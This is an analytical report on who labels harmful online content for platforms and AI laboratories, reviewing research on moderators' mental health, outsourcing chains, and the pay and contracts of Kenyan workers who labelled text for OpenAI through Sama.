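# Moving harmful-content labelling from people to AI, and who bears the costs that remain

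## Who labels harmful content and what the labels are for

Content moderators decide whether material posted on an online platform breaks its rules, and act on that decision. Annotators, or data labellers, attach labels to text, images or video so that developers can train or test an AI system on them. Either job can mean spending the working day on threats, filmed killings, child sexual abuse and descriptions of self-harm. AI models learn to filter such material by training on both groups' decisions, which is why *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from the Australian university RMIT, treats their work as the foundation of AI safety.

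A worker's exposure is the harmful material they see, hear, read or write. It can be counted in items or hours, but it also needs grading by severity, since a crude insult and a video of a beheading each count as one item. Two medical terms recur in discussions of its effects. Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a diagnosis that can be based on repeated work-related exposure to traumatic images. Secondary traumatic stress means trauma symptoms caused by exposure to other people's suffering.

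Moderation and annotation overlap in practice. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 81 workers, most of them in Kenya. Seventy-eight were or had been moderators, and 18 of them had also labelled data. *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) groups moderation, annotation and the testing of AI models for harmful output as a single kind of work. Distinguishing moderation from annotation is still useful in practice because a moderator's decision determines what happens to a post, while an annotator's label goes into a dataset.

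Some moderators are unpaid volunteers, including those who look after communities on Reddit and Wikipedia. *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (Gilbert, 2026) describes this work from the author's experience as a volunteer. In the 1990s, tens of thousands of volunteers ran chatrooms for the internet provider AOL, which paid 15 million dollars in 2011 to settle their lawsuit. The large commercial platforms and the AI laboratories rely mainly on paid workers.

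### One abusive post on a platform

Suppose someone comments under a video that the families of a religious minority in a certain town should be burned out of their homes. The comment is usually checked first by a classifier, a model that scores how likely each item is to belong to a category, such as graphic violence or hate speech. Large platforms sort posts by that score, as Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) explain in *CoPE*. If the score is very high, software deletes the comment and no reviewer reads it. If the score is very low, the comment stays up, at least until a user reports it. The doubtful cases form the remaining queue, the items that people still review after automated systems have decided the rest.

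Each reviewer on Facebook and Instagram has a queue of posts to review. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, a post whose meaning depends on context goes to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, who can pass it on to specialists inside the company. A racial slur, for instance, may be an attack or a form of self-empowerment, depending on who uses it. The order of the queue depends on how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules, so Meta would probably put a fast-spreading call to arson near the top.

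The reviewer reads the comment, finds the rule that covers it and removes the comment, with little room for personal judgement. Chakrabarti and colleagues describe the rules for frontline staff as deliberately black and white, so that hundreds of reviewers will give the same answer and a model can learn to predict it.

More people may see the comment afterwards. If its author appeals, a second reviewer may read it. It may also be included in an audit, which checks a sample of automated decisions, usually against gold labels. A gold label is a carefully checked human judgement used as the standard for scoring a model or another worker. Meta also audits a sample of its human reviewers' decisions, according to its *Helping reviewers make the right calls*. The number of people who read a comment can therefore range from none to three or four.

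Most of the posts that platforms remove are now taken down without human review. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the European Union in the first half of 2026, and Social Media Today reports that 94.1% of those removals involved no human review. People were involved in the remaining six million or so. Moderators saw more than that, because the figure excludes everything they watched and left up.

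### The same words in an AI laboratory

Suppose the comment's author pastes it into a chatbot and asks for ten more like it. That request can become part of a second kind of labelling work, which *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail. To build a classifier for harmful text, the OpenAI researchers started with a random sample of what users had typed, masked the personal details and ran the current version of the classifier over it.

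Harmful text is rare. Only 0.04% of the prompts the team sampled involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats. A labeller reading 10,000 random prompts would find about four on self-harm, too few to teach the classifier much. So the team drew items for labelling from three streams: some at random, some that the classifier already scored as probably harmful, and some with scores close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. This selection captured up to 22 times as much harmful material as random sampling. At that rate, 10,000 prompts would include nearly ninety about self-harm. The method improves the classifier by exposing labellers to more harmful material, but the paper discusses only the improvement.

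An outside annotator then reads the prompt and picks a category. OpenAI's scheme separated hateful text that threatens or calls for violence from derogatory stereotypes, and both from neutral mentions of a group, so annotators had to read closely. Auditors inside the company relabelled a sample, and their answers, called gold labels, were treated as correct. A random sample would have been useless for checking annotators too, because an annotator who marked every prompt as free of self-harm would be right 99.96% of the time. For each category, the auditors instead took ten items that annotators had marked as harmful and ten that the classifier rated more likely harmful than not. As a result, the auditors also read a far higher proportion of harmful text than ordinary traffic contains.

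People labelled some items more than once. The team periodically split its training data in two, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. It flagged items where the model's score conflicted with the existing label. If auditors found that more than 30% of a sample of flagged items were mislabelled, people relabelled the whole batch. Where real examples were too scarce, OpenAI used GPT-3 to generate passages about self-harm, which people also labelled, so labellers were exposed to harmful material that nobody had posted.

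A classifier can screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but changing how the chatbot itself answers usually takes human feedback, which is people's judgements of its answers, used to train it. When the training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model adjusts itself to earn a higher score, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes an early and well-known example. A worker may compare two answers and choose the better one, or score how badly an answer breaks a set of rules; *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes both forms. In the case of the abusive comment, one answer might be a refusal and the other a list of ten fresh threats. Although the choice is easy, the worker has to read the threats to make it.

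In AI feedback, another model replaces the worker. It judges the chatbot's answers against written principles, and its judgements train the chatbot. OpenAI used an early version when developing GPT-4, with classifiers made from GPT-4 itself checking whether answers broke rules that people had written.

Red-teamers, unlike annotators, try to make an AI model produce harmful output so that developers can find and fix the fault. For the chatbot in this example, that could mean posing as the author of the comment and trying different wordings until it produces the threats. Red-teamers therefore have to simulate harmful content as well as look at it. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) makes this point and notes the lack of research on red-teamers' mental health.

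### The chain of employment

Few of these workers are employed directly by the companies whose products they work on. A 2020 report from New York University's Stern School of Business found that social media companies gave the vast majority of moderation to outside vendors, the kind that also run customer-service call centres. These outsourcing firms employ moderators or annotators on behalf of platforms or AI laboratories. Sama, a San Francisco company with a large operation in Kenya, has moderated content for Facebook and labelled text for OpenAI.

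The other route is gig platforms, also called crowdwork platforms, which are online marketplaces where clients post small tasks and pay independent contractors per task. Clients can refuse to pay for work they judge poor. Whether a company keeps data work in-house or sends it out depends on the volume, the need for confidentiality and the skills required, according to research reviewed in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026). *Making Data Work Count* (2023), a study of India, records that clients had begun to move annotation from gig platforms to outsourcing firms, ostensibly for better quality control. *Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) finds that firm-like arrangements offer more stability than gig platforms, though workers outside the client company are at a disadvantage in both.

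On a gig platform, workers may know almost nothing about a task before they start it. Qian and colleagues open with a composite of documented cases, in which a task titled "Emotion Detection in Text Conversations" turns out to consist of messages to a suicide hotline. The task's designer was building a tool for mental health support and had given no warning.

*Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (Silva, 2026) counts at least 30 intermediaries that supply human data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them. The count is probably too low because it relies on public information, and the companies seldom say which intermediaries they use.

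Clients hold the power in this chain. A single client can account for 14% to 48% of an intermediary's revenue, while the client spreads its work over many suppliers. Google provided about 30% of the revenue of Appen, an annotation company, when it ended their contract in 2024. Appen then cut at least 100 direct employees, and nobody has published how many contractors lost work. Clients also set the specifications and deadlines, so the outsourcing firm is the legal employer but controls only part of the workload. When workers have gone to court, Google and Meta have replied that they are not the employer.

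The most obvious reason so much of this work went to lower-wage countries is cost. Pidoux and colleagues note that outsourcing firms hire university graduates in Africa for tasks that the technology industry regards as needing little or no qualification, which suggests that the firms went there for cheap labour rather than a particular skill. Protections for workers also tend to be weaker there. But wages alone do not explain where the work goes. French companies send work to Madagascar, a former colony where people speak French, and *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces similar links elsewhere, along with some that do not follow old empires. Governments have also encouraged outsourcing, as Kenya has done in response to youth unemployment.

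The resulting industry spans many countries and can easily move between them. Pidoux and colleagues found data work in 43 of Africa's 55 countries, mostly for North American and European clients. Mark Graham, who directs the labour research project Fairwork, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) that this mobility creates "a race to the bottom for wages, working conditions, protections". But plenty of the work has stayed in richer countries. Dublin has been a centre for moderation, and the people who train AI models now include underemployed writers and people who recently completed advanced degrees, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026).

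### Why a label outlasts the decision

When a reviewer deletes a comment about burning families out of their homes, the record of that decision is also a training example. Meta states that it uses every reviewer decision to train its technology. A classifier trained on millions of these records can then delete similar comments as they arrive, without anyone reading them. Moderators' work therefore both removes harmful content and produces the data used to automate its removal. Pidoux and colleagues argue that employers give moderators little recognition for producing this data.

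A label reflects the rules in force when the worker applied it, so a conventional classifier needs new labels and new training when the rules change. Labels also become outdated as slang changes and new kinds of abuse appear. Labels made for one classifier may not suit another. Markov and colleagues found that adding public datasets, which had different categories and sources, could make their classifier worse. Some recent models depend less on labels because they read a written policy and apply it directly, so developers can change the rules by editing the policy. Developers still need trustworthy human judgements to check whether such a model applies the policy correctly.

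### Three quantities that can move apart

If software can use old labels to make new decisions, workers' total exposure to harmful content may well fall. But exposure per worker depends on which items remain and how many people the company keeps to deal with them.

Total exposure to severe content can fall while each reviewer's exposure rises. In an invented example, a platform has 1,000 reviewers who each see 500 items a day, of which 50 are severe. AI takes over 80% of the items, mainly the easy ones, and leaves 100,000 a day, of which 30,000 are severe. Total severe exposure has dropped by 40%. If the platform keeps 200 reviewers, each still sees 500 items a day, but 150 of them are severe, three times as many as before. If it keeps 600, each sees 50 severe items, the same as before. Each reviewer's exposure therefore depends on how many reviewers the platform keeps, as well as on which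 items the AI leaves for them.

Real figures rarely allow this calculation. TikTok reported 6,354 moderators for the European Union in October 2024 and 3,738 in its August 2026 update, a fall of 41%, but the figures don't cover what the remaining moderators watch or for how long. Meta wrote in 2024 that better technology had let its reviewers concentrate on more severe and complex posts, and Qian and colleagues describe the same shift in annotation. But Meta also wants AI to take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, which would spare people some of the worst material. It reportedly plans to give AI more than 90% of review work for some formats.

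The way costs are shared can change independently of total exposure to harmful content and how concentrated that exposure is. A moderator with PTSD may bear the financial loss alone, or an employer, a platform or a public health service may pay part of it. Someone has to absorb the lost wages when a contract ends, and users bear the effects of the machine's mistakes when it deletes a lawful post or leaves a threat up. A platform could cut total exposure substantially and still leave former moderators to pay for their own treatment. The questions are therefore how much of the burden AI removes, how much it concentrates on the people who remain, and who bears the rest.

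## What reviewing harmful material does to people

A moderator watching a film of a killing is in no physical danger but can still learn fear from it, because people learn to fear things by seeing others get hurt. Psychologists call this observational or social fear learning. Watching other people suffer engages the amygdala, a brain structure that is also central to learning fear from direct danger. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who sees a serious crash on television and may afterwards avoid the badly designed junction where it happened. That is sensible, but a moderator who has watched hundreds of recordings of child abuse may start avoiding children, even though this protects nobody.

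In PTSD, ordinary sights, sounds or thoughts become associated with a traumatic event. They can then trigger flashbacks, physical alarm and intrusive memories (unwanted images or thoughts of the event), and the person begins to avoid these triggers. The diagnosis also requires lasting negative beliefs or emotions and signs of constant alertness, such as poor sleep. Gauthier and colleagues cite an estimate that 4% of people who go through a potentially traumatic event develop PTSD, and watching an event generally carries less risk than being in it. But moderators may review hundreds or thousands of items a day, and there is little research on exposure at that volume.

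Under the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5 (2013), a person can meet the exposure requirement for PTSD through repeated or extreme contact with the distressing details of traumatic events, as police officers do when they investigate child abuse. Contact through electronic media, television, films or pictures counts only when it is part of the person's work. A Facebook user who comes across a beheading video therefore doesn't meet the requirement by watching it, but a reviewer who removes such videos every day may. The reviewer must also have the symptoms of PTSD to be diagnosed with it.

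### What moderators describe

*The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators* (Spence and Bifulco, 2023) reports interviews with eleven paid moderators from eight countries, all of whom had reviewed child sexual abuse material. Images from work came back to them during sex with their partners, and some had to stop or deliberately think of something else. Being near children also brought the images back, and a couple of the moderators had started avoiding children, especially those who might become upset. One moderator slept two or three hours a night for a week because they were afraid to fall asleep. A couple of the women had grown suspicious of men in general.

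Many moderators had learned within a few months to shut down their feelings. One treated the material as a television series to analyse, to avoid thinking of the children as real people. Detachment made the work bearable, though it left a couple of them wondering what was wrong with them. Some said at first that the job hadn't affected them, then gave examples of past or present difficulties when the interviewers asked more questions.

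Moderators' symptoms seem to reflect the material they review. Spence and Bifulco quote a moderator from an earlier study who worked on hate speech and found themselves scanning every tattooed white man for hate symbols. Most of what social media moderators review is closer to hate speech than to child abuse, so research that focuses on the worst images may miss a common kind of harm.

The eleven participants volunteered after seeing online advertisements or hearing about the study from contacts or other participants. All were still in the job, so the interviews left out anyone who had quit because of it. People with something to report may also have been more willing to volunteer. The interviewers asked open questions and did not try to diagnose anyone, so the interviews can show what kinds of harm occur but not how often. The same limit applies to *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*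 (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024), in which psychiatrists in Barcelona describe a single patient with PTSD from moderation work.

### Questionnaires and diagnostic interviews

Gauthier and colleagues, psychologists at the University of Washington, tried to measure how common these illnesses are. They collected data between June 2021 and August 2024 with funding from Microsoft, which they say had no role in the design, analysis or publication.

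The larger sample consisted of 166 moderators, recruited by email through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines that worked with a major technology company. Nearly three quarters were men, the average age was just under 28 and most earned the equivalent of 30,000 dollars a year or less. They spent an average of three hours a day on distressing material, and about two thirds reviewed child abuse. Each completed standard questionnaires online for a 50-dollar gift card. On average they reported 13 intrusive memories from work in the previous two weeks.

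Each questionnaire has a cut-off score above which a person probably has the condition. Of the 166 moderators, 43 (25.9%) scored above the cut-off for PTSD, and 48.5% scored above the one for depression. More than two thirds had at least moderate physical symptoms, such as headaches or stomach trouble, and 18.3% drank at hazardous levels.

The paper also gives a PTSD rate of 47.8% and at one point describes it as about half the sample. That rate is the same 43 people as a share of the 90 respondents whose answers indicated that they had experienced a qualifying trauma. Among all moderators in the sample, the rate is 25.9%.

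The American sample was much smaller, but the researchers examined it more thoroughly. It included 19 moderators in the Seattle area and, for comparison, 26 people who labelled data or provided technical customer support and did not expect to see distressing content. The two groups had similar incomes, education and working hours. Besides the questionnaires, everyone had a structured diagnostic interview with a trained interviewer, and licensed psychologists reviewed the ratings every week. Gauthier and colleagues report the following results from the first round:

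| Measure | 19 moderators | 26 data labellers and support workers |
|---|---|---|
| Passed PTSD cut-off on questionnaire | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Current PTSD at interview | 5.3% (1 person) | 0% |
| Passed depression cut-off on questionnaire | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Current mood disorder at interview | 15.8% (3 people) | 0% |
| Past major depression at interview | 57.9% (11 people) | 26.9% (7 people) |
| Moderate or severe physical symptoms on questionnaire | 89.5% | 50.0% |
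| Hazardous drinking on questionnaire | 10.5% | 38.5% |

Five of the 19 moderators reached the PTSD cut-off on the questionnaire, but the interviewers diagnosed only one. The questionnaire adds up how much each symptom troubles a person, so someone can get a high total from bad sleep, irritability and low mood, which depression or a difficult month can also cause. An interviewer asks about each symptom and diagnoses PTSD only when the required combination is present. Five people are far too few to predict how many of the 43 probable cases among the international moderators would be confirmed by interview, but at the same rate of one in five it would be about nine. The sample of 19 is also too small to establish the true rate of PTSD, since one case in 19 is statistically compatible with any rate from below 1% to about 26%.

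Gauthier and colleagues compare questionnaire rates of about 26% among moderators with general-population surveys in which between 0.2% and 8.4% of people had PTSD in the past year. Those surveys used diagnostic interviews rather than questionnaires, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. The 5.3% that the Seattle interviewers found is within the general-population range.

Interviewers rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as much more severe than the comparison group's (d = 1.50, meaning the averages were one and a half standard deviations apart), but symptom severity on the questionnaire did not differ significantly between the groups. The scoring rules probably explain much of this discrepancy. Interviewers rated symptoms only in people they judged to meet the DSM-5 exposure requirement, which included all 19 moderators but only one of the 26 people in the comparison group. The comparison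 group's average of 0.04 is what 25 zeros and a single score of 1 would produce. On the questionnaire, about two thirds of the comparison group reported some kind of trauma and could score for its effects. The moderators' average at interview was only about 5 out of 80, so the large effect size reflects mild symptoms in one group and almost no scorable symptoms in the other.

The interview results for depression don't depend on the exposure requirement. But the paper's statement that moderators were eight times more likely to have a current mood disorder is based on three people, and three months later the groups no longer differed on depression. Nobody had assessed the moderators before they started, so their high rate of past depression could mean that moderation had made them ill, or that people with a history of depression were more likely to be doing the job. The researchers point out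 that customer support is also stressful, so the comparison group may have been less healthy than office workers in general, and it certainly drank more than they did.

The comparison provides little evidence about annotators who label harmful text, such as threats and self-harm content, for AI laboratories. The researchers included data labellers in the comparison group only if they did not expect distressing content, which would have excluded these annotators.

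### Who takes part in a study

Survey results also depend on who chooses to respond. In *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2024) studied how common distress was among moderators and which features of the job went with it. They circulated an anonymous survey through professional networks and social media and asked moderators to pass it on. Their main measure was the CORE-10, ten questions about distress in the past week with a maximum score of 40. Of the 188 moderators who completed it, 47.6% scored 13 or more, a level associated with clinical depression. But nobody knows how many moderators saw the survey and didn't respond, and those harmed by the work may have been more likely to take part.

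*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) addressed this weakness by repeating the survey inside one international company that moderates content for the entertainment industry. Of the roughly 200 moderators there, 160 answered, and 33.75% of them scored 13 or more. Because so few people were missing, self-selection can't move the figure very far. It would have been 27% if none of the other 40 had reached that score and 47% if all of them had.

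The fall from 48% to 34% could reflect distressed people having been more likely to answer the open survey. Differences between the groups could also explain it. The company's moderators were younger, more often male, mostly based in Asia and newer to the job, and about 44% came across distressing content less than once a month or never. The company's own staff distributed the link, which may have made some people cautious, and the company approved the final manuscript. Even so, the average score of 10.7 was more than double the 4.7 found in a general population sample, and the high response rate makes it hard to attribute that gap to a few unhappy volunteers.

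The highest figures come from Kenya, where former Facebook moderators are suing Meta and the outsourcing firm Sama. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, examined 144 of the 185 claimants and classed 81% as having severe PTSD (Stockwell, 2024, *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*). But Booth (2024), in *Facebook moderators sue over severe PTSD*, describes all of the more than 140 diagnosed moderators as severe cases, and reports that Kanyanya also found generalised anxiety disorder and major depression.

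A senior psychiatrist made these diagnoses, so they are stronger evidence about each individual than a questionnaire score. They also suggest that the illness lasts. Kanyanya saw the moderators about a year after they had stopped the work and wrote in an affidavit that many were "still in a precarious emotional state", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Events in that year, including the dispute itself, may have added to their anxiety and depression.

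The 81% rate, however, applies only to the people examined. They had joined a claim for psychological injury and volunteered for an assessment that their lawyers would file in court. Moderators who felt well had less reason to do either. If none of the 41 claimants who weren't assessed had severe PTSD, the rate among claimants would still be 63%, but the claimants were not a random sample of the workforce. The assessments are strong evidence that well over a hundred people from one workplace were seriously ill, but only weak evidence about moderators elsewhere. The claims of lasting harm were still in dispute when *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reported on them in November 2026.

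Working conditions may also explain part of the gap between Nairobi and the other samples. The Kenyan moderators worked eight to ten hours a day, and their daily material included murders, suicides and sexual violence. The international moderators in Gauthier's sample spent about three hours a day on distressing content. No study has used the same diagnostic interview in both settings, so the effect of the work can't be separated from the effect of how people were selected.

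Psychological measures may not carry over from one country to another. Gonzalez and Matias (2025), in *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review*, examined 143 studies that had tested such measures in related occupations and found serious gaps in regions where moderation is common. A cut-off that works well in Seattle may count too many people as distressed in Bogotá or too few in Manila. Spence and DeMarco suggest that workers in some Asian workplaces may under-report distress because employers there expect emotional restraint.

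Gonzalez and Matias also distinguish measures for diagnosing one person from measures for studying an occupation. Insurers and courts need a diagnosis, but a company testing a new shift pattern may learn more from average scores. Many moderators would find it hard to get a diagnosis. The review reports 0.2 mental health professionals per 100,000 people in Kenya and 0.4 in India.

### Whether less exposure means less illness

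The health argument for automating this work depends on whether people who see less harmful material are less ill. Spence and colleagues found that they were in both of their surveys. In the company sample, moderators who saw distressing content every day averaged 16.9 on the CORE-10, compared with 12.7 for those who saw it weekly or monthly and 12.3 for those who saw it less often. Scores for secondary trauma followed the same pattern, at 51.5, 42.8 and 42.6.

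The scores drop sharply from daily to weekly exposure, then hardly change as exposure becomes rarer. If exposure causes this difference, seeing distressing material weekly instead of daily helps a moderator a good deal, but reducing exposure further has almost no benefit. However, the "daily" category includes both moderators who see one upsetting video each morning and those who see a hundred, so the survey can't show whether halving the hundred would help.

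Moderators' symptoms may also affect how much exposure they report. They estimated their exposure at the same time as they described their symptoms, and someone who is already anxious may find more of the material distressing or remember more of it. In the 2024 survey, Spence and colleagues tried to limit this by asking about content that the average person might find upsetting. That helps, but anxiety could still affect a moderator's judgment of what the average person finds upsetting.

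The 2024 survey found a similar difference between moderators exposed daily and those exposed less than once a month. The relation was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for whether moderators talked to colleagues about distressing material, received feedback on how their work helped users, and felt bad about taking breaks. The paper concludes that supportive colleagues and feedback reduce the harm from exposure.

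Support may protect people, but the analysis didn't test this directly. Researchers would need to compare the effect of exposure in supportive and unsupportive workplaces. The survey analysis instead added support as a separate factor and found that it overlapped with exposure. Employers who give people the most disturbing queues may also offer the least support, which would produce the same result even if support protected no one. Guilt about breaks could result from heavy exposure, or be a symptom of distress, as the authors acknowledge. And with fewer than 200 people, a real effect can easily lose statistical significance when a model includes more factors.

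Gauthier and colleagues found that the number of hours a day people spent on distressing content did not significantly predict the severity of their PTSD or depression in either sample, which appears to contradict the surveys. Taken alone, this result would suggest that using automation to cut those hours does little good.

The finding depends heavily on the other factors in the regression, which also included the number of intrusive memories a moderator had from work and how distressing the worst of them was. A regression estimates the effect of one factor while holding the others constant, so this one tested whether moderators with longer hours were more ill than others whose intrusive memories were equally frequent and distressing. But intrusive memories are a likely route by which exposure causes illness, and they are among the symptoms that define PTSD. The regression could therefore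 show no effect of hours even if every additional hour did harm, much as a study could miss the effect of smoking on breathlessness if it compared only smokers and non-smokers with the same amount of lung damage.

The moderators' hours also varied little. The most common answer was two hours a day in the international sample and three in the American one, perhaps because employers had already set limits. This makes it hard to detect the effect of longer hours, and the estimate is imprecise. For the 90 trauma-exposed international moderators, an extra hour a day was associated with a change in PTSD score of anywhere from 0.6 points lower to 1.9 points higher. At the upper end, four extra hours would add more than seven points, on a questionnaire where 27.5 is the threshold for probable PTSD. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger relation could appear at longer hours, and they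 recommend limits on daily exposure.

Staff turnover can also hide a link between the amount of exposure and harm. Moderators in Spence and Bifulco's study described an early period in which new colleagues either adjusted or quit. If the most disturbing queues drive out the people they affect most, those who remain will look unusually resilient, and a survey of current staff will underestimate the harm. This bias could affect every study here except the Kenyan assessments, which examined people who had stopped doing the work.

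Another part of Gauthier's results gives evidence about exposure without the problem of the shared regression. The Seattle moderators spent 4.7 hours a day on distressing content, far more than the comparison group. They rated the distress of their worst intrusive memory from work at 3.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.5 in the comparison group. Three months later, the moderators reported about 11 such memories in two weeks, and the comparison group reported about four. Fear learning would predict this kind of harm, although the groups may have differed in other ways before they took their jobs.

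The evidence as a whole favours a dose relation, with the clearest difference between daily and less frequent exposure. It doesn't show how many cases of illness a given reduction in exposure would prevent. To estimate that, researchers would have to assess moderators before their first shift and follow them through changes in workload, and Gauthier and colleagues call for such studies. Long-term data are scarce. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (2025) tracks self-reported wellbeing for 18 months, but in moderators who were using a resilience programme, so it can't isolate the effect of the work.

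### Work culture, stress and coping

Other factors were more closely linked to illness than hours were. The strongest link in Gauthier's data was with how often people had negative thoughts about themselves, such as "I'm a loser". Moderators under more stress in general had worse depression in both samples. So did those who relied on avoidant coping, which includes denial, distraction and drinking. Spence and DeMarco also found more distress among moderators who coped by avoidance, and less among those who tackled problems directly.

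The data don't show that moderators fall ill because of their own habits of mind, or that employers should respond by hiring tougher people or training them to think differently. Thinking of oneself as a loser is a symptom of depression as well as a possible cause of it, and people who are ill tend to avoid things. Gauthier and colleagues did find that negative thoughts at the start predicted more severe symptoms three months later. But they didn't account for how ill each person was at the start, so the result may show only that people who were already ill stayed ill.

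Workplace culture had a weaker association. Moderators rated 13 statements about whether their company took wellbeing seriously. Lower ratings were associated with worse depression in both samples, but had no significant association with PTSD. In the international sample, culture and hours of exposure had associations of similar size with depression. Their standardised coefficients, which put different factors on a common scale, were 0.16 and 0.10, ignoring direction. Only culture's was statistically significant. The paper emphasises the organisation over the amount of exposure, but the difference between the coefficients is too small to rank one above the other.

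In practice, the same employer decides both exposure and support. A quota determines how many items a moderator sees and how much pressure they work under. Several of Spence and Bifulco's interviewees said that managers pressed them about their numbers without considering what they had been watching, and that managers who had done the job were more likely to understand. A moderator with a high quota, a hostile manager and no time for breaks has more exposure and less support, which is why it is hard to separate the two in surveys.

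If the employer cuts staff as AI takes over the easy decisions, the remaining reviewers may still see severe material every day, and the group that did so had the worst scores in Spence and DeMarco's survey. Automation would help these reviewers only if the employer used the time it saves to shorten their hours on severe material or to give them days without any.

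## Pay, contracts and secrecy in moderation and annotation work

The company that sets a reviewer's hours also sets the pay, the contract length and what the reviewer may say about the job. Outsiders rarely see these terms, but a journalist saw contracts, payslips and internal messages from a project that the outsourcing firm Sama ran for OpenAI in Kenya.

### OpenAI's contracts with Sama

In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, for labelling written descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reconstructed the project from the contracts and interviews with four of the workers. About three dozen people worked in three teams, one for each subject. Their labels helped train a classifier that OpenAI later built into ChatGPT to catch toxic text before users saw it.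 OpenAI said the work also helped it remove such text from training data.

Three of the workers said Sama expected them to read and label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the figure was 70. Passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Someone labelling 250 a shift would have about two minutes for each, and could keep up only if most were short. Perrigo cites no document that shows which figure is right. The difference matters for health as well as pay, since the workers' figures imply two to three and a half times as much exposure as Sama's.

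OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work. Most labellers were on the lowest grade, with a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month and a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit. Perrigo puts their take-home pay at $1.32 an hour, or up to $1.44 if they exceeded every target. Quality analysts, who checked the labels, could take home up to $2. Sama gave a higher range of $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax. It also told the news site Quartz that it paid 26,600 to 40,000 shillings ($210 to $323) a month, according to BigDATAwire.

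These figures are more consistent than they seem. The basic salary and bonus add up to about $240 a month, which is within Sama's monthly range. Over 20 nine-hour shifts, that is $1.33 an hour before any tax, close to Perrigo's figure. Sama's top rate of $3.74 is the outlier. For the same hours, it would come to about $670 a month, twice the top of the company's monthly range. It presumably applied to more senior staff, but Sama declined to say which roles earned it. An ordinary labeller probably took home between $1.30 and $1.50 an hour.

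Sama also told Quartz that it paid more than double Kenya's minimum wage, but Kenya has no single minimum wage. Perrigo used the rate for a receptionist in Nairobi, $1.52 an hour, which was slightly more than most of the labellers took home even with the bonus. Sama was evidently using a much lower rate, because its lowest salary was more than double the minimum only if that minimum was below 13,300 shillings a month. Sama also claimed that the pay was comparable to $30 to $45 an hour in the United States. For that to be true, a dollar would have to buy about 25 times as much in Nairobi, which is not credible.

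The $12.50 rate was six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama replied that the rate also had to cover premises, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders, so the difference was not all profit. If the workers' account of their quota is right, OpenAI paid 45 to 75 cents for each labelled passage, and the labeller received 5 to 8 cents of that.

### Why the work ended early

In February 2022, Sama began a separate pilot project for OpenAI, collecting sexual and violent images. It delivered 1,400 images, and OpenAI paid $787.50 for them. A billing document listed some of the images under OpenAI's internal code for child sexual abuse. Within weeks, Sama had cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months ahead of schedule.

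Sama said that OpenAI had asked for illegal categories only after the pilot started, and that Sama had dismissed the employees who accepted the request without proper checks. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication, and said it had never wanted images of child abuse and had not opened the files. Labellers heard other reasons for the end of the OpenAI work. One recalled human resources staff saying at a meeting that Sama no longer wanted to expose employees to such content. Four said that managers blamed an article in TIME, published on 14 February, about Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Three days after the article, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. Given the timing, either the pilot or the bad publicity could have been enough to prompt that decision.

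Most of the labellers moved to lower-paid projects without the $70 bonus, and some lost their jobs. The bonus was paid for each month of exposure to harmful content, so it stopped once they no longer did that work. Anyone who still had symptoms then had to cope with them on a lower income.

### The petition to parliament

In July 2023 four former workers, Richard Mathenge, Mophat Okinyi, Alex Kairu and Bill Mulinya, petitioned Kenya's National Assembly on behalf of the team. They alleged that Sama had hired them on temporary contracts that did not properly describe the job (Musau, 2023, *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*). They said they had received no psychological support and had developed PTSD, depression and other severe illnesses by the time the work ended abruptly and Sama sent them home.

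They asked parliament to investigate Sama and similar firms, and to examine whether the Ministry of Labour had protected young workers. They also wanted it to regulate the outsourcing of harmful technology work and to withdraw the licences of companies that exploited Kenyans. Finally, they asked it to add exposure to harmful content to the occupational hazards in Kenyan health and safety law, a narrower change that could have wide effects.

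Counselling evidently existed, so the claim that there was no support at all is probably too strong. The dispute is over whether workers could use it and whether it helped. Okinyi said that the counsellors didn't understand the work and that sessions "were never productive", according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Perrigo's interviewees also said that sessions were unhelpful, and rare because of pressure to meet targets. Two said that Sama offered them only group sessions. Sama disputed this and said that licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups.

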